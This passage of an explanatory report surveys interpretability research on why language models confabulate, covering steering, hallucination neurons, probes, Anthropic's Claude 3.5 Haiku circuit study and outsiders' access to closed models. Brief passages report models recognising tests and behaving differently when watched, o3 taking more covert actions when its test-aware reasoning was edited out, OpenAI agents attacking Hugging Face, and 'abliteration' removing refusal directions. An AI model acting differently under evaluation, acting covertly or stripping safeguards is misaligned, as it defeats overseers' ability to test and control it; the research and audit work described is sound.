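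Ardoin and colleagues also reduced confabulation in the other question types by steering with only the direction from the celebrity questions. Moderate steering left answers about real entities mostly intact, but with extreme steering the model lost facts about them. Steering in the opposite direction increased confabulation up to a point, after which it declined, possibly because the intervention was disrupting the text.

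One control experiment by Ardoin and colleagues suggests that their direction plays a different role from the features Ferrando and colleagues found in Gemma. They asked questions that mention a name but need no knowledge about it, such as what the last letter of "Marie Curie" is. A classifier trained on these questions did no better than chance on the original ones. The direction therefore seems to reflect how the model responds to a factual question about an unfamiliar name. The Gemma features, by contrast, were active on names in ordinary sentences that contained no question. The direction and the features may be successive stages of one process, in which the model first registers the name and then selects a type of answer, but neither team traced both stages in one model.

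The steering effect also appeared in a reproduction on Falcon-Mamba, which has no attention heads, so the effect there cannot depend on heads that retrieve facts. If the result holds up, models can control confabulation in a similar way even if they retrieve facts differently.

In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model's confidence depends on the same parts as its recall. They studied eight models with 2 to 13 billion parameters from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. They sampled 32 answers to each question and trained a linear probe on the last layer to predict the share that were correct. They used the probe's output as their measure of the model's confidence.

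Teplica and colleagues then blanked out the name in a question and restored the model's activations one location at a time. Most of the locations that brought back the correct answer also brought back the probe's confidence. Switching off whole attention and MLP layers gave similar results. They conclude that confidence comes mainly from the attempt to recall the fact, rather than from a separate check. This fits the finding that unfamiliar names disrupt the attention heads that retrieve facts.

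The "shared circuits" in the paper's title are circuits that recall and confidence share within each model, not circuits that Llama and Gemma have in common. Some of the agreement is unsurprising because the researchers trained the probe to predict accuracy. They left confidently wrong answers out of the restoration experiment because a model that lacks the answer has no correct recall to restore. The experiment therefore covers the mechanism that fails in a confabulation, but doesn't test confabulation directly.

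### Neurons that predict false answers

In *H-Neurons* (December 2025), Gao, Chen and colleagues searched for individual neurons that predict hallucination. The paper covers a wider range of models than the others, with two each from the Mistral, Gemma and Llama families and sizes from 4 to 70 billion parameters.

They asked each model questions from TriviaQA, a general-knowledge benchmark, and sampled ten answers to each. They kept 1,000 questions with ten correct answers and 1,000 with ten false answers and no abstentions. The false-answer set overlaps with confabulation but doesn't match it exactly. It includes learned misconceptions as well as guesses that change from run to run but are always wrong. It excludes questions that a model sometimes gets right, such as the sotorasib question.

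For every neuron *j* and token, they measured how much the neuron contributed to the output of its MLP layer:

contribution(*j*) = ‖output due to neuron *j*‖ / ‖output of the whole layer‖

Here ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. They averaged this number over the tokens that contain the answer, such as a person's name, and separately over the rest of the response. Then they trained a linear classifier to distinguish the answer tokens of false responses from everything else, using an L1 penalty on the size of the weights to push most of them to zero. The neurons that kept a positive weight are the "H-Neurons" (hallucination-associated neurons). These made up between 1 and 35 of every 100,000 neurons in a model.

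To test the selection, Gao and colleagues compared it with classifiers trained on the same number of random neurons. The table shows the percentage of responses each classifier labelled correctly for TriviaQA and for questions about invented things, such as who manufactures the medicine "volor pri octacap".

| Model | TriviaQA, random neurons | TriviaQA, H-Neurons | Invented, random neurons | Invented, H-Neurons |
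|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 61.7 | 78.4 | 80.9 | 91.1 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 61.1 | 81.0 | 57.4 | 86.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.0 | 76.9 | 56.9 | 71.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 65.2 | 83.6 | 58.2 | 95.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.1 | 70.1 | 50.6 | 43.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.4 | 82.7 | 69.6 | 96.7 |

The H-Neurons also did better than random neurons on biomedical questions and on a second general-knowledge benchmark in all six models. On questions about invented things, they did better in every model except Llama 3.1 8B, where they scored 43.1% against 50.6% for random neurons. This exception is serious because invented things are the clearest cases of confabulation. It doesn't rule out a signal for them in Llama 3.1 8B, since Ferrando and colleagues found an unknown-name feature in the same model. The neurons that separate its true answers from its false ones on TriviaQA are probably not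 the ones that respond to an invented name.

In all three model families, Gao and colleagues found that a small set of neurons can predict false answers. They selected neurons separately in each of the six models and never matched a neuron in Mistral to one in Gemma or Llama, so the result does not show that the models share a mechanism. The sets could do quite different things in different models.

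Gao and colleagues then multiplied the activity of the H-Neurons by factors from 0 to 3 and measured the effect on four kinds of behaviour:

- accepting a false premise, such as a question about a cat's feathers
- following misleading information in the prompt
- giving up a correct answer when the user doubts it
- complying with harmful requests

All four behaviors generally became more common as the activity increased, though not steadily in every model. In Gemma 3 4B, for instance, the tendency to give in to a doubtful user rose and then fell. The increase was steeper on average in the three smaller models than in the three larger ones.

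Gao and colleagues infer that the neurons encode "over-compliance", a general tendency to give users what they seem to want, and that confabulation is one of several behaviors it produces. They may be right, but the neurons would then be less specific to confabulation than a confabulation circuit should be. Of the four tests, only the one with false premises comes close to measuring confabulation, and none measures how often a model invents facts about an unfamiliar name.

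### A re-examination of the neurons

In September 2026, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues tested these claims in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, using Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a related medical model of the same size and design. They confirmed that a classifier using small sets of neurons can predict false answers. They measured its performance with AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen false answer a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one, where 0.5 is chance. For Gemma, the classifier's AUROC was 0.81 on TriviaQA, 0.97 on biomedical questions and 0.63 on the third benchmark. For MedGemma, it was slightly lower on each.

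Intervening had much smaller effects. Switching off the selected neurons lowered Gemma's accuracy on TriviaQA from 49.6% to 47.2%, and MedGemma's accuracy on biomedical questions from 48.6% to 47.7%. Both drops were statistically significant. But switching off random neurons in the same layers also lowered Gemma's accuracy, to 48.2%, so only about one percentage point of its drop was specific to the selected neurons.

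Accuracy fell without the neurons, which is also puzzling because one might expect it to rise if they cause false answers. Cavus and colleagues counted abstentions as incorrect, so the drop could mean that the models abstained more often, which would support the original claim. It could also mean that the intervention slightly damaged the models, a possibility the researchers did not test. Doubling the neurons' activity also lowered accuracy, to 49.0% in Gemma and 46.7% in MedGemma, which suggests that confabulation doesn't simply rise and fall with their activity.

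Cavus and colleagues also examined whether the selected neurons are special. Across the three benchmarks, the method selected 22 neurons in Gemma, counting each benchmark separately, and 19 of them had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the method had left out. This is a known weakness of the L1 penalty. When two neurons' activations rise and fall together, the classifier would work almost as well with either one, and the penalty tends to keep one and drop the other more or less arbitrarily.

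The selection was unstable, as one would expect from this. When the team repeated the selection on resampled data, the overlap between two selections (neurons in both, divided by neurons in either) averaged between 0.45 and 0.69, depending on the benchmark. When they replaced the L1 penalty with one that spreads weight across correlated neurons, at most a quarter of the original selection remained among the top-ranked neurons. No neuron was selected for all three benchmarks. But a classifier trained on one benchmark still worked on the others, so the information seems to be spread across groups of neurons from which the method selects only a sample.

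The study selected three of the same neurons in Gemma for TriviaQA and in MedGemma for biomedical questions, far more than chance would produce. This is the only overlap between models that it found, and it is weak evidence for premise 2 because the two models belong to the same family, and fine-tuning a model for medicine leaves many of its neurons doing what they did before. Cavus and colleagues say that claims about other model designs need tests on Llama, Qwen or Mistral.

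### Ruling out clues in the question

A classifier that uses a model's activations may predict when the model will abstain without detecting anything about what the model knows. For example, if a model abstains mostly on questions about recent events, and these questions usually mention a year, a linear probe could predict abstention by detecting "2025" in the activations. A program given only the question could make the same prediction.

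*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) introduces ConfabQA, a benchmark of 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. It has 143 questions about well-known facts, 153 about obscure facts that were probably in the training data, and 488 about events after the models' training data ends. The obscure questions matter because models often get them wrong even though they are not about recent events. For example, Qwen3-1.7B confidently named the wrong winner of the Best Actor award at the 1968 Oscars.

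For each model, Kazei trained a linear probe to predict, before the model produced any tokens, whether it would abstain or answer incorrectly. He then trained four classifiers without using the model's activations. The simplest used the words of the question, and the one with the most information also used the question's subject and expected difficulty. Only the probe's margin over the best of these four classifiers is evidence about the model's internal state.

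The margin was 7.4 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 for Gemma 2 2B. For Llama 3.2 3B it was 2.2, which is within the variation between different splits of the data. All 147 of Qwen's abstentions were on recent events, so Kazei repeated the comparison using only questions about recent events, and the margin rose to 9.6 points. Llama's margin may be small because the model gave very few wrong answers on this benchmark to compare with its abstentions. On two other question sets, its probe beat the classifiers by 18 and 25 points.

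So all three models carry some internal information about whether they are about to abstain, but the benchmark has weaknesses. An automated check of 400 questions about recent events flagged 22 for wrong reference answers or false premises and 43 for ambiguity. Qwen3-1.7B also graded the answers, including its own. When a stronger model with web access regraded Qwen's own answers, its grades agreed substantially with the originals, and Qwen's probe still beat the word-based classifier.

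None of the other studies reports this control in the same form. Ardoin and colleagues' test with the last letter of a name addresses part of the problem. Interventions address it differently, because they change the activations while keeping the question the same.

### Several directions for abstention and none for confabulation

Kazei looked more closely at Qwen3-1.7B, whose abstentions nearly all begin with a phrase like "As of my knowledge cutoff". He pushed its activations along the probe's direction once, just before the first token of the answer. The table gives the results for 30 questions of each kind. The size of the push is relative to the length of the activation.

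| Original response | After a push away from abstention (1.2×) | After a push towards abstention (0.9×) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 10% abstain | 97% open like an abstention, 30% abstain |
| Abstention | 77% become wrong answers | 100% still abstain |
| Correct answer | 93% stay correct | 57% stay correct |

Steering Qwen's activations away from abstention produced confabulations and no sign of hidden knowledge. Steering them towards abstention nearly always changed the opening of the answer, but most of the wrong answers stayed wrong. For example, the model would begin with "As of 2024" and then state a false fact. Making the model begin with the same words, without changing its activations, also led it to abstain about a third of the time. The steering direction therefore seems to control the first word, after which the model continues the text as usual.

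Kazei found two more directions by other methods. One was a sparse autoencoder feature associated with the word "as", and the other came from searching directly for the one that most increases the probability that a response opens by abstaining. All three directions had much the same effect, although the angles between them ranged from 50° to 81°. Unrelated directions in a space this large would be almost exactly 90° apart. One model can therefore have several distinct directions that trigger abstention, so finding different directions in two models would not show that the models work differently.

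Kazei then searched the autoencoder's 32,768 features for one that marks confabulation and found none. The features most associated with wrong answers tracked the topic or the phrasing. The search covered one layer of one model, and the autoencoder captured only about half of the variation in its activations, so the search could have missed such a feature. The finding doesn't contradict the H-Neurons result, because Gao and colleagues compared false answers with correct ones, in model families other than Qwen, while Kazei compared false answers with abstentions.

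Kazei thinks Qwen confabulates by default, meaning that it answers every question, even when it lacks the fact, unless something triggers abstention. He considers this the reverse of what researchers found in Gemma 2 and in Claude 3.5 Haiku (see "What Anthropic found inside Claude 3.5 Haiku"). He thinks those models abstain by default and that recognised names suppress the abstention.

The contrast Kazei draws between Qwen and Gemma is less clear than he suggests. Gemma abstained much less when Ferrando and colleagues removed its unknown-name direction. If abstention were the default, Gemma should have kept abstaining without this signal of unfamiliarity. The results fit a model that needs some sign of unfamiliarity before it abstains, which is closer to Kazei's description of Qwen.

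### How far the open-weight families agree

Premise 1 holds in a limited form. In Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, researchers have found a signal of unfamiliarity that affects both whether the model declines to answer and how it retrieves facts. This mechanism holds the model back from answering, and when it fails, the model confabulates. None of these studies has traced the complete path from an unfamiliar name to an invented answer. Researchers looking for a separate mechanism that produces confabulation have found neurons that predict it better than they control it.

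Whether premise 2 holds depends on which of the four senses of sharing is meant. Open-weight models differ even in their behaviour. The three models that Kazei tested each answered between 30% and 32% of his questions correctly. But when they failed to answer a question about recent events correctly, Llama 3.2 3B abstained 97.5% of the time, Qwen3-1.7B about a third of the time, and Gemma 2 2B somewhere in between.

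The best evidence that the model families use the same algorithm is that steering towards abstention works in Gemma, Llama and Qwen. Steering towards answering gives inconsistent results. With a steering vector about a third as long as the activation, Qwen kept only 40% of its abstentions, while Gemma 2 2B kept at least 26 out of 30 with vectors up to roughly the activation's full length. Adding the known-name feature did not reduce abstention in Llama 3.1 8B, though Ardoin and colleagues increased confabulation in Llama 3 8B with a different direction. These differences might arise because the teams steered at different layers and strengths, or because the models turn the same kind of signal into a decision in different ways.

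Training could plausibly explain the second possibility. Ferrando and colleagues found their features in base models, and Gao and colleagues' classifiers still predicted false answers when applied to the base versions of all six models. This suggests that the signals form while a model learns to predict text, and every developer's models learn to do that. Developers then use different methods to teach their models when to abstain. For example, Llama 3's developers generated abstentions for questions that the model answered confidently and incorrectly, but Kazei found no comparable step in the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma.

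Kazei suspects that this training step also explains another difference. On the PopQA question set, a linear probe predicting whether an answer would be correct beat the question-only classifiers by 24.9 points in Llama 3.2 3B but by only 4.4 in Qwen3-1.7B. Size probably doesn't explain the gap, since the margin was only 5.8 points in the larger Qwen3-4B. When Kazei applied the probes to other question sets, Llama's kept 81% of its advantage over always guessing the most common outcome, while Qwen's and Gemma's lost theirs. But Llama differs from the other two in many other ways, so the explanation remains a guess.

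Whether the families share the same features is still untested. Several models have a feature or direction related to unfamiliar names, but nobody in these studies fitted a map between two families and checked that one model's unknown-name feature makes the other abstain. The only evidence of shared components is the three neurons in Gemma and MedGemma. The open-weight families therefore share a coarse version of the algorithm, in which a sign of unfamiliarity makes abstention more likely, but it has not been shown that they produce that sign in the same way or that it has to be equally strong in each.

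Most of these models are also small. All but three, which are from the H-Neurons study, have at most 14 billion parameters. Interventions tended to have weaker effects in larger models, both between Gemma 2 2B and 9B and across the six models in the H-Neurons study. If that trend continues, an intervention that reliably makes a small model abstain may have much less effect in a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

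## Why outsiders cannot examine the internals of closed models

Almost every experiment in the previous section required researchers to read or change a model's activations. Outsiders could repeat one on a GPT, Claude or Gemini model only if the developer exposed those activations, and ordinary users get only text. There are several levels of access between text and the full weights, and each would permit some of the experiments.

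### Five levels of access

Auditors of AI systems call text-only access "black-box" and full access "white-box", with shades of grey in between. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, listed the techniques that each type allows. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, later divided the types more finely. For research on confabulation, five levels matter:

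| Access | What a researcher can do | Experiments it would permit |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Send prompts and read answers | Clustering repeated answers; rewording questions |
| Token probabilities | See how probable each possible next token was | More precise versions of the same tests; comparing patterns of scores |
| Fine-tuning through the developer | Supply training examples and question the altered model | Checking how training in abstention spreads between topics |
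| Activations | Read internal values and, if the interface allows it, change them | Linear probes, sparse autoencoders, steering |
| Full weights | Copy, alter and run the model independently | All of the above, repeatable by anyone at any time |

A researcher who can only exchange text with a model can ask it about invented diseases and count the false answers. Farquhar and colleagues' work on GPT-4 needed only text. Kazei's question-only classifiers would also work on a closed model, but only as the baseline that a linear probe has to beat.

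Token probabilities save a great deal of sampling. The standard error of a rate *p* estimated from *n* sampled answers is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), so if a model abstains on 10% of runs of a question, a researcher needs 900 runs to bring the error down to one percentage point. Qwen3-1.7B begins nearly all its abstentions with "As". If a closed model also began its abstentions with one particular token, the probability of that token would give a rough estimate from a single query. The estimate would be rough because a model can begin that way and still state a false fact. Probabilities would also help to distinguish algorithms that give the same answers with different patterns of scores, like the Clock and the Pizza, if the researcher knew which patterns to look for.

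Some developers let customers fine-tune a closed model. The customer supplies examples, the developer's servers adjust the weights, and the customer can then query the result. Charnock and colleagues mention OpenAI's GPT-4o, which customers could fine-tune through Microsoft's Azure service. A researcher could train such a model to abstain on invented proteins and then ask it about invented airports. If it abstained there too, that would be consistent with a general signal for unfamiliar names, like the direction that Ardoin and colleagues found in Llama 3 8B. But the training might have created the signal, so the experiment would reveal little about the original model.

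If researchers could read a closed model's activations, they could run most of the searches in the previous section, including Ferrando and colleagues' search for an unknown-name feature. They could also fit a linear map between the closed model and an open-weight one. Charnock and colleagues place changing activations at a deeper level of access. Researchers would need that access to test whether activations control false answers, because activations can predict false answers without controlling them, as with the H-Neurons.

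Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which outsiders run any analysis they like on the developer's servers but cannot take the weights away. Of the techniques they list for examining a model, this access rules out only copying the parameters. A developer could therefore permit nearly every experiment on confabulation without publishing a model.

Researchers have recovered limited facts about a closed model's output layer, such as its size, through the model's interface. But identifying a circuit requires knowing the features in earlier layers and how they connect, and the size of the output layer doesn't show either.

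Many recent models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, but this text is not a reliable view of the internals. Casper and colleagues note that models' explanations of their decisions tend not to match how they reached them. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) gives a more recent example from Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic looked for signs that the model recognised a test as a test. These appeared in its written reasoning 0.8% of the time, and only in its activations 6.5% of the time. A model might likewise represent a name as unfamiliar without writing anything about it. There may also be less reasoning to read in future. According to Mills's *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did, although OpenAI says it did not intend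 this.

### Obstacles to behavioural tests

A researcher who has only a model's text output still has to work out which part of the system produced it. Casper and colleagues point out that a tester with black-box access can't study the model separately from the system's other parts, such as a filter that screens its answers.

System prompts, the instructions that a developer places before the user's question, could easily distort a study of confabulation. Kim and colleagues found far fewer confabulations when the instructions invited a model to say "I don't know". If one closed model's hidden prompt contained such an invitation and another's did not, the two could behave very differently even if they shared the same circuit. Charnock and colleagues include the system prompt in the minimum information that a developer might give evaluators. Evaluators who have the prompt can tell whether a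 model fails to answer because it is unable to or because of an instruction.

Web search would also undermine the test, because the answers would depend on the search results as well as on what the weights store. A product may also route easy questions to one model and hard ones to another, so a researcher who pooled the answers would be treating two models as one. Using the programming interface instead of the consumer app can avoid some of these problems, but outsiders still depend on the developer's account of what runs behind the interface.

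Outsiders also depend on the developer for information about the training data. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes Anthropic's description of the data behind Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The description lists public web pages as of March 2025, non-public data from third parties, material from contractors and consenting users, and data that Anthropic generated. The models shouldn't know about events after March 2025, but for an obscure older fact, nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether it was missing from the data or the model learned it and can't retrieve it. Many developers of open-weight models also keep their data private, but researchers can at least look for traces of the fact in those models' activations.

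How a model retrieves facts can also depend on its design. Falcon-Mamba, for example, has no attention heads, so it must retrieve facts differently from Gemma, which has them. An outsider who doesn't know a closed model's design can't predict how it retrieves facts.

Results from closed models are hard to check later because developers may update or retire the models. By contrast, Cavus and colleagues could test the claims about H-Neurons nine months after Gao and colleagues published them because anyone can still download the same Gemma 3 4B. If a developer doesn't announce an update, a researcher may mistake its effects for ordinary variation between runs. Charnock and colleagues argue that independent replication requires continued access to a version after a newer one has replaced it. They also warn that query limits can leave a study with too few answers for statistically significant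 results.

### Why developers withhold weights

The main public argument for secrecy is the risk of misuse. A developer can cut off someone who misuses a closed model, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded. CBS News reports that Anthropic banned accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. People can also remove the safeguards from a model with open weights. One common method, "abliteration", stops a model from refusing requests. A search for "abliterated" on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, returns more than 8,000 results. Abliteration typically works by finding the direction associated with refusal and removing it, much as Ferrando and colleagues removed the unknown-name direction. The access that would let researchers test a confabulation circuit would also let others switch off refusals.

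The other reason companies restrict access is competition. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, such as information about computing power and training. Charnock and colleagues note that even without direct access to the weights, outsiders can learn details of a model's size and design from token probabilities, and might be able to reconstruct some of the weights from activations and gradients (which measure how the output responds to small changes inside the model).

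Developers disagree about whether releasing model weights increases or reduces risk overall. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights, arguing partly that they let outsiders find and fix vulnerabilities. Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought it at least as likely that open weights would make safeguards harder to develop.

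The risk of misuse is a good reason for developers of the most capable models not to publish the weights. It is a much weaker reason to deny all outsiders access to the activations, because a developer can choose who gets access and what data they may take away.

### The case for deeper access

In January 2024, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of leading closed models had only black-box access and limited documentation. Casper and colleagues argued that month that black-box audits can prove a failure exists, by finding a prompt that causes it, but that no finite number of prompts can rule one out. Their example was a model that might adapt its answers to a user's politics. An auditor with black-box access could only collect examples of its answers and look for a bias, but one with access to the activations could check whether a classifier can tell from them if the user is conservative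 or liberal. If it can't, that is stronger evidence that the model won't treat the two groups differently.

The same applies to confabulation. If no probe could separate real names from invented ones in Claude's activations, that would be strong evidence against a shared unfamiliarity signal. No set of Claude's answers could provide equally strong evidence. The result still wouldn't be conclusive, because the researcher might have chosen the wrong layer or the wrong kind of probe. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that these methods are imperfect.

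*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. It points out that black-box tests show what a system would do in practice and don't rely on any theory of how it works. That is an advantage for someone measuring how often a model confabulates, but it is the problem for premise 4, because a test that works for any mechanism can't easily tell one mechanism from another.

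Casper and colleagues suggest several ways to grant deeper access without leaks. Auditors could work on the developer's premises under confidentiality agreements, as inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency do at nuclear facilities. Or they could write their tests on a mock version of the model and submit them for the developer to run on the real one. The second arrangement would suit confabulation research well, because a team could develop its search for an unknown-name feature on Gemma and Llama, send the code to a developer, and receive only the scores and the change in abstention. The code would have to search every layer, because the same function can sit at different depths in different models. Casper and colleagues caution that nobody has yet worked out how to make such an interface both flexible and secure.

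Access had improved only a little by 2026. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators were still often limited to black-box tests. They also found that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI considers 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. Developers can also leave an evaluator out. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the UK institute did not receive Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, although government researchers had tested earlier systems at several stages of development.

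In a joint project, researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI were able to edit the written reasoning of OpenAI's closed model o3 and measure how often it then took covert actions. When they removed passages in which o3 speculated that it was being tested, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. They intervened on the model's text, not its activations. Apollo Research now argues that evaluators should receive activations by default whenever a model might be behaving differently under test. The EU code already says that a developer's own evaluators should have access to activations where appropriate, and Apollo Research wants outsiders to have the same access.

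### Whether embedded evaluators will see activations

In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside researchers working inside the company with access similar to an employee's. That month, both companies and Google signed a White House accord that includes a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that the accord did not specify how the reviews should work.

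Anthropic began giving outsiders more access in October, starting with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Six METR employees have roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, but they can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Their access might include activations, since Anthropic has used activations in its own safety checks, as with Mythos Preview. If so, METR could learn whether adding a particular direction makes Claude abstain, but without the architecture it couldn't fully describe a circuit, because it wouldn't know what the circuit's components are.

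OpenAI announced its arrangements in November, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Goodfire, which specialises in model internals, is the clearest case of an outsider that will see something like activations. IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作*, a Chinese news report, says that Goodfire will have access to internal signals during training and will analyse the models' internal computations to find unwanted behaviour. The exact limits of this access are vague, though, and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises OpenAI and Goodfire for leaving "deep access" undefined.

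The other three have different tasks. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month study of whether models try to subvert their developers' controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment evaluations, which test for behaviours such as deception. METR will assess alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering assessors source code, training data and model checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), depending on what each assessment needs. Access to checkpoints may only mean permission to prompt them, which is how Charnock and colleagues use the term, rather than access to their weights.

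Critics doubt that these arrangements give assessors employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed free to talk to its employees. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

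The public may not see everything the evaluators learn about internals. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question. Goodfire's primary audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it plans to publish some results. Goodfire also has financial ties to both companies. IT之家, citing The Information, reports that OpenAI discussed buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Anthropic invested $1 million in it in 2025.

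None of these projects has confabulation as its stated subject. Goodfire's tools could probably search for an unknown-name feature in a GPT model, but the company's task is to monitor training runs. For now, the most detailed public evidence about confabulation inside a closed model comes from Anthropic's study of its own model (see "What Anthropic found inside Claude 3.5 Haiku").

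## What Anthropic found inside Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic has access to Claude's internals that outsiders lack. In March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues published a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight production model released in October 2024. In one case study, they traced why the model abstains on some questions and confabulates on others. Because they changed features inside the model and recorded its answers, their evidence about Haiku doesn't depend on premise 4, the inference from similar failures to similar mechanisms.

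### How an attribution graph works

To find features in Haiku, Anthropic trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's MLP layers. The transcoder has 30 million features. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, it reproduces what the MLP layers compute, so researchers can estimate how much one feature raises or lowers another.

For each prompt, Anthropic's researchers ran this imitation with Haiku's own attention patterns and added correction terms for whatever the features failed to reproduce. They drew the result as an attribution graph, in which the nodes are features and the edges show how one feature influences another. They then removed the weak nodes and edges and manually grouped features with related meanings.

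The graph describes the imitation, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. To test it, the team changed groups of features in the real model. Part of this test is circular. The method holds features at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so some effects before that layer are bound to agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's final answer.

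### Michael Batkin and Michael Jordan

A chatbot normally receives text with markers that separate the user's message from the assistant's reply. Without those markers, Haiku continues the text. Given "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball" and began to describe the game. In ordinary text, a sport usually follows words like these, so Haiku named one even though it had no information about Batkin.

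When the researchers restored the markers and asked which sport Batkin plays, Haiku apologised and said it could find no definitive record of him. In the attribution graph for the start of the apology, features related to sport promote the name of a sport, while competing "can't answer" features promote the apology. In other text, the "can't answer" features are active when the assistant lacks information or questions a user's premise.

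Features that respond to the dialogue format activate the "can't answer" features. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Haiku, when acting as the assistant, declines to answer by default. Features for unfamiliar names also activate the "can't answer" features, and they too seem to be on by default. A general feature for first names helps activate the unfamiliar-name features, so the model treats a name as unfamiliar unless something suppresses them.

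When the researchers asked Haiku which sport Michael Jordan plays, features specific to Jordan activated "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppressed the "can't answer" features. Haiku answered "Basketball". Both the Jordan features and general features for naming a sport promoted that word.

A simple inequality captures the proposed mechanism, although Lindsey and colleagues don't write it this way. The model abstains when

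*D* + *U* − *K* > *P*

*D* is how strongly the dialogue format pushes the model to abstain, *U* is how strongly an unfamiliar name does so, *K* is how strongly a known name or answer suppresses abstention, and *P* is how strongly the model is pushed to give some answer. For Batkin, *U* is high and *K* is close to zero. For Jordan, *K* is high enough to reverse the result.

### A familiar name and an unknown answer

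Both of those responses were appropriate, so the team also looked for a confabulation that occurred without intervention. They asked Haiku to name a paper by Josh Batson, a co-author of the study, and it said it could not confidently name one. The graph resembled Batkin's, in that the "can't answer" and unfamiliar-name features were active and the "known answer" features were not.

The researchers then asked Haiku for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features from the Jordan prompt were active, though more weakly, and they suppressed the features that would have led Haiku to decline to answer. Haiku recognised Karpathy's name, and the suppression followed even though the model could not name one of his papers.

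Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, explains such errors as cases where Claude recognises a name but has no other information about the person. That doesn't quite fit this example, because the false answer was a landmark paper in deep learning, Karpathy's own field, so Haiku probably had some information about him. A better description is that recognising a person can suppress abstention even when the model lacks the fact requested. A confabulation circuit of this kind would be most dangerous for questions about moderately famous people, whose names the model recognises without having the details.

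Lindsey and colleagues are cautious about calling this self-knowledge. The features may reflect what the model has learned, or only an estimate, based on a person's fame, that the model can answer. The Karpathy example fits the second explanation better.

### What happened when the researchers intervened

| Question | Change to the features | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | Activate "known answer" and "known entity" | Haiku names a sport, such as chess |
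| Jordan's sport | Suppress "known answer" | Haiku sometimes gives an uncertain reply, such as "Hypothetical" |
| Jordan's sport | Activate the unfamiliar-name features | Haiku does not abstain |
| Batson's paper | Activate "known answer" | Haiku confabulates, with a stronger effect at higher strengths |
| Karpathy's paper | Suppress "known answer" and "known entity" substantially | Haiku eventually abstains |

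Most of these results support the proposed circuit. The Karpathy result is particularly useful because the researchers had not induced the confabulation, and they reversed it by suppressing the features they thought were responsible.

The failed intervention on the Jordan question is harder to interpret. The suppression from Jordan's name may have been too strong for the unfamiliar-name features to overcome, which would be compatible with the circuit. But the real connection between those features and abstention may also be weaker than it appears in the graph. Lindsey and colleagues don't settle this. They generally had to change features by amounts that were large compared with the features' normal activity, which they take as a sign that they have found only part of the mechanism.

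The study also doesn't report how often any of this happens. It describes individual prompts and gives no confabulation rate before and after an intervention. Even how often Haiku gives the chess answer is unclear, because Anthropic says that it claimed "quite consistently" that Batkin plays chess, whereas Lindsey and colleagues describe the sports as seemingly random.

Another limitation is that the examples are, as the researchers acknowledge, a biased sample. Their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they present are successes. Even in these, they say they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They fixed their feature labels before measuring the effects of interventions, which makes it harder to adjust the explanation to fit the results, but they did not formally preregister their hypotheses.

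The study shows that a circuit of this kind can operate in a closed production model, but not what share of Haiku's confabulations the circuit explains. All four examples are about people, and a false answer about a chemical reaction or a court case might have a different cause.

### Haiku and the open-weight models

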